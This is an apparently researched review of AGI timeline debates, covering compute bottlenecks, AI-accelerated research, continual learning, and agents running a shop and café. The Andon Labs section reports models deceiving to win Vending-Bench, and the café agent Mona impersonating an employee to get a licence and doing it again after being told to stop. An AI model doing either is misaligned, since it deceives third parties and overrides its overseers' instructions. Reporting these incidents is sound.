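Tom Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to an explosion, but doubts that elasticities estimated from factories are a good guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, far beyond the range over which anyone has tested the formula. Long-run estimates also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because people eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

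Davidson also finds the lower estimates of the ceiling implausible. The economic estimates he has heard of imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress by a maximum of between 2 and 100 times. He doubts any maximum below 10, because such researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and he grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

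The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for how capable they are. On this point, Davidson cites the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are not much data, but most people who have worked in research would agree that one excellent colleague can be worth several average ones.

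Davidson's best argument is that algorithms which make AI more efficient also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow as software improves, so acceleration again requires r to be above 1, whatever the elasticity.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those, because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has been falling for ten years. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

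The latest evidence partly favours Erdil, who had argued that the most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this pattern holds, AI researchers without new chips would find less to improve. Cunningham and colleagues add that the pattern may exist only because companies were buying ever more chips and so had little reason to search for algorithms that suit a fixed number.

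Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that bottlenecks hardly matter early in an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion in which effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He was not sure whether he disagreed with Epoch about the conclusion, and their numbers are close. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, Erdil's tenfold speed-up means an annual improvement of 3^10, or about 59,000-fold. Erdil's event has to last only a few months, which makes it more likely, but it also has to happen by 2035.

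Forethought's researchers also expect an explosion to be less extreme than the word suggests. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

### Automating everything else first

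Erdil and Barnett expect explosive growth to come from AI doing ordinary jobs across the economy, not from AI research. They argue that formal research accounts for little of past growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that private and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. They therefore think a company that wants to make money from AI should automate ordinary work, and they expect several disruptive waves of job losses before AI transforms science.

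Some economists would say these figures undervalue research because they leave out the benefits to other firms that copy its results. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research produced all productivity growth not due to labour or equipment, increasing research spending by a given percentage would still raise output only about half as much as increasing labour by the same percentage.

Their case for where most of the value will come from seems strong, but it doesn't settle the dispute over timelines, because a small part of the economy can be automated first. The people who run AI companies are very interested in AI research and don't need anyone else's permission to automate it. If their research then accelerated sharply, it would not matter much that research had accounted for a fifth of productivity growth in the 1990s.

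Epoch tried to model the broader process in GATE, which simulates how investment in computing power leads to automation, and how the added output pays for more investment. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, someone who worked on GATE calls it complex and says it has over forty parameters. Such a model helps researchers find which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but they still have to measure the parameters.

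Cunningham and colleagues show how the two kinds of loop combine. In their model, growth accelerates when three effects add up to more than 1: AI improving its own algorithms, AI revenue paying for training compute and data, and AI revenue paying for the computing power used in research. So the software loop can help push the total above 1 even if it is too weak to accelerate growth alone. AI companies' revenue has grown so fast in 2026 that the money might arrive before the broad automation Erdil is waiting for.

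### Evidence from inside the AI companies

When Erdil and Davidson wrote in 2025, there was little evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. There is now much more, but most of it comes from companies describing themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts how its staff went from asking chatbots for snippets of code to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports the resulting share of code written by AI, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's spending. The other company figures below and the survey of technical workers are in Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

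| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by its model Claude | 80%, up from under 5% before Claude Code | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to spring 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Self-reported by Anthropic's staff |
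| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | Self-reported in a METR survey |
| How often Claude beat humans at research decisions | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Daily AI spending by OpenAI's median researcher | About $600 in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February | Self-reported by OpenAI |
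| Anthropic's overall pace of AI progress | Nearly 2 times its historical rate | Estimated by METR in November 2026 |

The reported gains shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Code per engineer has gone up eightfold, staff feel four times as productive, and METR thinks progress is about twice as fast. Research bottlenecks would produce this pattern, though some of it may also be that AI writes wordier code and that people overrate tools they like. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, as METR guessed, then AI alone has made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. That is already close to the ceiling of 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights. If the speed-up keeps growing, such a low elasticity will become hard to defend, but 0.7 would still fit.

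Tasks that only humans can do are a bottleneck too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to Amdahl's law, which programmers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If AI does half of a project a hundred times faster and humans do the rest at the old speed, the project takes just over half as long. If AI does 90%, the project goes about nine times faster. An economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it gets more research out of each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. While that share is large, cheaper AI labour doesn't help much. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't address Erdil's main objection.

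AI agents may also be finding the easy improvements first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the LessWrong version, gives examples from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human researchers contributed Muon, a training method that came out of original research and cut the training time by 21%. On a different problem, an AI system beat the best human code for one calculation in a protein-folding program by more than 15%. The experts who set the problem said its strategy was similar to the best humans' but better executed.

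Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition has three factors:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They put the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points the index rises when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. So each index point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

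The index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and even that falls short of the roughly twelvefold increase needed. The top of the range in METR's survey, a twofold increase, works out to only about 4% per point.

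This is the most careful attempt so far, but the result depends heavily on the estimate for algorithmic efficiency. The tripling used here is an estimate from 2024, and the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all the software that goes into a model. Using the newer estimate raises the returns to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI's sudden increase in AI coding suggests that research inputs are also growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

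The 9% is also an average over more than a year. The gain per point has probably been rising, because a step between two recent models helps researchers far more than a step between two early ones did. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Epoch AI was more definite. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye asked in a headline whether AI can automate AI research yet and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

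Even a real acceleration might not reach Erdil's milestone. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code that a computer can check, from the broad abilities that most jobs need. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI gets better at remote work only at the usual pace. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but add that a narrow system might discover how to learn efficiently from new experience, and the broad abilities could then follow quickly.

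## Dwarkesh Patel on learning at work and the dispute over slow adoption

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main thing missing from today's AI is the ability to learn from new experience. He interviews AI researchers on his podcast, where some guests put AGI two years away and others twenty. In June 2025, Patel (2025) explained why his own forecast lies in between. He was very impressed by language models and thought they really do reason. But he doubted they could replace employees until they had continual learning, meaning they could make lasting improvements from experience on the job.

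### What an employee learns in six months

Patel came to this view by trying to use the models. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so a language model ought to be very good at them, but he rated the models five out of ten.

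Patel thinks people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and keep making small improvements. This is how a person who starts at five out of ten gets better. His editors noticed many small things about what his audience liked and what excited him, and became extremely good. A model may start out better than the average person, but its user is stuck with the abilities it came with.

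The usual remedy is to write the model better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student tries to play Charlie Parker from the notes, having never touched the instrument. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

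Models do learn a little within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it produces are bad. Its suggestions start to improve after he rewrites them and explains what was wrong, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Developers can save some of this by having the model summarise its work, as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code does when a session gets long. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even worse outside programming, where less of the work is text.

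AI companies can also train a model on a particular task with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but somebody has to build a practice environment and a way to score the results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who expected AGI late. Her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day.

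### 2028 for taxes and 2032 for learning on the job

Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. Anthropic researchers had told him to expect this by the end of 2026. He thought it would take longer because an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because there is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet.

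His second date, 2032, was for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but seven years seemed to him long enough to find one, since the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier.

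Patel's 2032 date is close to that of the median guest at the February 2026 summit, who gave 2033, although that milestone included physical work. He disagrees with others more about what would happen without new ideas. One of his guests, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, thought companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if AI progress stalled, by collecting data on each task. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

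He also thinks AGI will come either this decade or much later. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown more than fourfold a year, which cannot continue much beyond 2030. He therefore expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after that. If AGI has not arrived by the dates he gives even odds, the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

Patel still expects enormous changes once AI can learn on the job. Copies of a model could pool what they learn, so in effect a single AI would be learning every job in the economy. It might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", which would come from AIs doing ordinary work rather than AI research.

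### Could AI researchers find the missing ability?

An AI 2027 co-author replied to Patel that their only serious disagreement was over continual learning, which the co-author gave about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. By then, the co-author expected AI to be speeding up AI research so much that a discovery due in 2032 at the normal pace would arrive within the year. AI 2027 describes a gradual transition, in which a company retrains its model on new experience every week, and later every day, until it finds a more elegant method.

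Patel later called a version of this argument "super implausible". People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubted that AIs without a child's ability to learn would find it. AIs wouldn't need this ability to invent it, but lacking it would hinder them more in research than in most jobs, because research consists largely of learning from failed experiments.

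He also pointed out that AI companies pay a supply chain of other firms to build environments that teach AIs to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if AIs could soon learn these skills at work, and that an automated AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides. This argument seems weaker, because a company that expects AGI in three years still needs revenue in the meantime, and Patel concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools to a model once instead of to every copy.

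Ryan Greenblatt, who also had a median of about 2032 for "things going crazy", disputed the claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He guessed that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. An AI could do the same, though it is currently worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example. Both are matters of degree, and both are improving.

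Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, or more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be vastly superhuman almost at once. So he expected companies to get by for some time with less efficient learning and far more data and practice. He also thought that on most useful tasks, the bottleneck was something other than learning efficiency. In software engineering, AI agents could not yet match people who had three hours to work, mainly, he thought, because the agents were confused or bad at acting on their own.

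### Are companies slow, or is AI not good enough?

Patel's experience with his transcripts is only one user's, so to show that the problem is general, he points to how little large companies were using AI to change their work. The other common explanation for this limited use is diffusion, the slow spread of a technology into use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue from outside the AI-risk community, have worked out this explanation in the most detail. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt the products. Adoption can go only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and saw large gains only decades later, after redesigning their buildings and the way people worked. AI could similarly be capable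 for many years before it transforms the economy.

Patel calls this explanation "cope". He quotes Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants join the economy immediately, and notes that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks an AI worker would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a stranger is risky, but a company that had tried one copy of an AI would know what the next was like. If today's models were as capable as human workers, he argues, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He said AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that level. The gap was nearer three orders of magnitude when measured against Erdil's $20 trillion, and it will be two if revenue reaches the $200 billion a year that Wiblin expects by the end of 2026.

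The comparison with immigrants somewhat understates the delays, since a foreign doctor may wait years for a licence, but that is still much shorter than the decades electrification took. The two sides also seem to have different technologies in mind. Companies are already organised around workers who can do a whole job, so another such worker fits in, whereas a tool that does 60% of the job forces the company to rearrange the remaining 40%. That kind of change is what took factories so long.

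Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI 2027 team in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. Slow diffusion therefore gives little reason to expect a slow transition once AI can do whole jobs, though it may explain why the economy looks normal before then.

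The two explanations make different predictions. If organisations are the obstacle, use should rise slowly even in work that AI already does well, and keep rising for years after the models stop improving. New companies without old habits should adopt AI faster than established ones. If ability is the obstacle, use should stay low wherever the models fall short, even in companies eager to adopt them, and jump soon after a model becomes good enough.

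Programming has followed the second pattern. Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers announcing in December 2025, soon after they got Claude Opus 4.5, that AI agents were now really good. They had not waited for anyone to reorganise their companies. This fits what Zvi Mowshowitz had written in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, about his own use of AI. He wrote that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. But programmers can adopt AI unusually easily, because they can often install a tool themselves and automatic tests catch many of its mistakes. Someone who believes in slow diffusion would therefore also expect them to adopt it first.

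Each side can explain the results of GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders by then were AIs, and people might have been less generous to the model. One could conclude that AI can already do this work and companies are slow to use it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI concluded instead that the tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard, because a benchmark needs clean, self-contained tasks that can be scored quickly. A fairer test would be to look at work that people are already willing to let AI do entirely.

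### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has run several such tests by putting AI agents in charge of businesses. Nobody has to persuade a reluctant manager to adopt AI in these businesses, so if one does badly, slow adoption is not the reason.

The simplest test is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, handling orders, prices, customer complaints and suppliers who may try to cheat it. The score is the money in the account at the end, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). An Andon Labs slide reproduced in AI Engineer (2026) lists 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

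In mid-2025, models finished with about $1,000. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, roughly a tenfold improvement in a year. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, so the best model made roughly a sixth of that. The gap may partly reflect how odd the winning strategy is. Wiblin says it involves persuading suppliers to nearly give their stock away and then selling only items with very high margins.

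The score also depends on how ruthlessly the model acts. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a newer model made less money than its predecessors, apparently partly because it behaved better. Earlier versions had used deception to win. A model can therefore score low because it did not cheat, which makes the benchmark a less clear measure of business ability.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a real shop. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and manages two human employees. The founders say they want to find out what AI can and cannot handle, and are not after profit.

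Luna copes fairly well with daily management. It tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, and one clerk calls it a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna decided in August to fire an employee for being late, leaving the shop unattended and charging snacks to the company card. But according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Luna also repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks the same clerk to pick it up. The clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

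Luna had $94,000 when the shop opened in April, $64,000 about three months later and $60,000 in September. The shop lost $34,000 in total, slightly less than five months' rent of $37,500. Only about $4,000 of that was lost over the summer, less than one month's rent, so either business improved or somebody else was paying some of the bills. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers, which makes an improvement seem less likely.

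The café in Stockholm is doing worse. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hired the baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. The café opened in mid-April and took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). By July total sales had reached only $10,378, and the bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months of trading. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as customers spent.

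Some of Mona's decisions were foolish. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed out the problem, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also made up the floor plan for the outdoor seating application. While trying to get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee, and after being told to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

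The café's losses alone are weak evidence, because most new cafés fail and Andon Labs did not open a second one with a human manager for comparison. The errors are better evidence, because a person of average competence would not have made several of them, and resistance to new technology cannot explain them.

Another test, the AI Village, gives groups of models projects such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Wiblin lists among their successes raising $2,000, gaining 98 newsletter subscribers and gathering 23 people in a park. The models used to forget what they were doing, and now they mostly spend too long planning. A further test, AA-Briefcase, gives models about a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and stakeholders who want different things. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement of a task only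 about 3% of the time. This scoring is strict, since a good human consultant would sometimes miss a requirement too.

### Is continual learning the missing ability?

So far the evidence supports Patel's claim that ability is missing. It is less clear that the missing ability is continual learning.

The improvement in coding agents counts against Patel. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the AI industry was preoccupied with Patel's interviews, whose guests said AI would need continual learning, or some other major change, before it could do significant jobs. Coding agents became useful within two months, but Wiblin could find no progress on any of those supposed obstacles. Greenblatt's account fits better, since he had said the agents were held back mainly by being confused and bad at acting on their own.

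Patel can reply that he always treated programming as a special case. Most of what a programmer has done is written down in the code, so an agent that remembers nothing can read it and continue. In other work, much of the experience exists only in people's heads. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* noted that training models to reason had made them much better at maths and coding but had not enabled them to book a flight. A senior employee of an AI company had hoped that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks, so this result had led him to expect AGI later.

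The mistakes in the shop and café are of several kinds. Luna's requests to pick up the electrical cover are what Patel would predict, because a human manager would need to be told only once. The mistakes with the eggs and canned tomatoes look more like poor common sense. Wiblin thinks Luna's biggest weakness is that it hardly thinks about long-term strategy, and he blames training, since the results of a strategy take months to appear and are hard to score. An AI with a perfect memory might still have this problem. But an AI that learned well from experience might gradually stop making all these kinds of mistakes, as inexperienced human managers do.

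Wiblin would most like to know whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, but nobody has found a good way to compare the two. He says models have gone from failing catastrophically at messy work to merely failing. The tenfold gain on Vending-Bench suggests that AI can improve quickly at messy work, at least in a simulation.

### Anson Ho tries to automate his own job

Ho suggested a test that takes fewer resources, in which people give AI some of their regular tasks and judge the results themselves. In February 2026 he tried it with three tasks from his work at Epoch AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

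| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for Epoch's economic model GATE | A working website with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from data he supplied | Readable, but he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

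The third task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious copying. Claude, working in his browser, could not copy the whole document at once and ended up reading it screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT's browser agent did better until it reached the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho saw this as an example of Moravec's paradox, because the AI struggled most with the parts of his job that he finds easiest.

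His date for this task agrees with a rough calculation from METR's figures. Ho cites a finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones. If the headline horizon is five hours, the horizon for visual computer use is 3 to 7.5 minutes. Reaching two hours would take between 4 and 5.3 doublings, which puts it in 2028 at two doublings a year, or in the second half of 2027 or slightly earlier if the horizon doubles every four months.

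The article comes closest to testing Patel's claim directly. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, which fixed some problems and introduced others. He thought poor data analysis, poor graphs and a lack of context about what he likes held Claude back. Better memory would have helped with only some of these problems. Patel's own sessions were more encouraging, since his model at least improved until the session ended.

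Ho's forecast for the first task already looks cautious. He guessed that the task would take a person several days, and he expected AI to manage software tasks that take a person about one day by December. By November, results on METR's newer tasks suggested that the best models could manage tasks that take a person about a working week.

Even so, Ho does not expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks. If AI prepares better podcast questions than he does, he can focus on follow-up questions during the conversation. He expects this to continue for a handful of years after 2029, and thinks that people who reduce a job to a list of tasks will usually predict its automation too early.

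### Patel's position since December 2025

Patel made a similar admission in December, when he wrote that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised, and he expects to be surprised in the same way again. He thinks that by 2030 AI companies will have made real progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that something else will still be missing.

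He no longer expects continual learning to arrive as a single breakthrough. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and companies are still improving that ability. He expected one of them to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. That would be between about 2031 and 2036, which is consistent with his earlier median of 2032. He expected AGI, defined as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within the next decade or two. Like Hanson, he thought rivals would copy any breakthrough too quickly for one company to pull far ahead. He does not seem to have published a new date since.

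In the same essay, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people with long timelines. He published it the month programmers were discovering Opus 4.5. If Wiblin's estimate for the end of 2026 is right, the hundreds of billions in revenue that Patel expected by 2030 will arrive about three years early.

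## Steven Byrnes on why language models will not become AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never have the kind of continual learning that matters for AGI, because they are the wrong sort of algorithm. Patel, by contrast, expects AI companies to give them better and better versions of it. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, meaning an AI that learns by the same principles as the human brain, but nobody has found the algorithm for it yet.

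Byrnes's dates are not especially late. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he guesses "probably 5 to 25 years", or 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody really knows. That range includes 2033, near its early end, which was the median at the February 2026 summit. He disagrees with most of the community much more about how AGI will arrive. He expects a small group with little equipment to go from an obscure research project to superintelligence within two years, and he is baffled that so many sensible colleagues put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

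By Byrnes's standard, an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. People can do this without a different kind of intelligence guiding them, but in 2025 he thought AI still needed humans to hand out tasks and keep the project on track. The AI-run shop and café of 2026 also fell far short of his standard.

### The cortex as an existence proof

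The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks all of it runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns everything from vision to mathematics. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and that design changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet it let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution selected for. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that people could write as a program.

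Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the six layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that anyone with a complete and correct theory could turn it into a program that does whatever the cortex does. Since the existing simulations are toys, he infers that no one has found the algorithm yet.

Byrnes uses industrial design to show how much he expects from AGI. An economist might expect people to spend years adapting AI to the job, while a colleague who believes in language models might expect other AIs to adapt it. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to become an industrial designer can just learn how. Someone replying to the essay thought this distinction mattered little, because an AI that can quickly and cheaply design its own training for a new skill still ends up with the skill.

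The usual objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof can be hard to find but look elegant afterwards. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades, until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that this algorithm is one of them.

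The important part of the brain may also lie elsewhere. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, expected the main gap between humans and language models to be there. AGI might then be a language model with some extra parts. Byrnes replied that AI researchers already know the useful tricks in the rest of the brain, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help. Another commenter complained that Byrnes's most controversial claims rest only on his intuition. This is partly fair, since he says the essay will not defend his belief that language models cannot scale to superintelligence, though he has since defended part of that belief.

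### Imitating people and working things out

Language models get most of their ability from learning to predict human text. Byrnes thinks this makes them powerful quickly but limits them roughly to what people already know. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand will say "huh?", whereas a model in training becomes more likely to produce that sentence in that context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

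In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026, Byrnes argues that even a model that imitates people well would not pick up their ability to learn from experience. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. Over a million steps, it improves by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned. A second network is trained to predict the program's moves throughout this process. Its weights are then fixed, like those of a language model in use.

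Byrnes thinks the imitator will not discover strategies better than any it saw. To do that, it would have to simulate millions of steps of a different learning algorithm, each building on the last, without changing its own weights. He sees no practical way to find out where those steps lead except to run them.

For the same reason, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, but cannot imitate how the person changes during that month in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field. Human geniuses sealed off from the world for a hundred years would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he thinks a group of language models would not, however long their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

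Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely frames continual learning as a matter of managing context. Byrnes thinks this confuses information with understanding. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. Nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token it passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks one pass has too few layers to build all these concepts in order. The weights have not changed by the next pass, so the model understands the textbook no better than before.

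The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that the model can write down what it has worked out. The next pass starts from a helpful explanation, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. Companies could also train models to write explanations that suit their own early layers. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. Nobody has tested this experimentally. Other commenters thought he had found a limit of the transformer that would apply however it was trained.

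The same critic added that AI may not need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because the fields involved are already well developed. This point matters more for timelines than the dispute about layers, because if the critic is right, language models could start an intelligence explosion without the ability that Byrnes says they lack.

His argument also doesn't cover systems that keep changing their weights. One commenter cited February 2026 work by the company Sakana, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model's weights. Byrnes doubts that anything like this will amount to real continual learning, but he doesn't argue for that view in the post.

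Much weaker forms of learning could still be valuable, and companies could be satisfied with one that would not produce a new science even in a hundred years. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and longer context will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

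### One gaming card and thirty person-years

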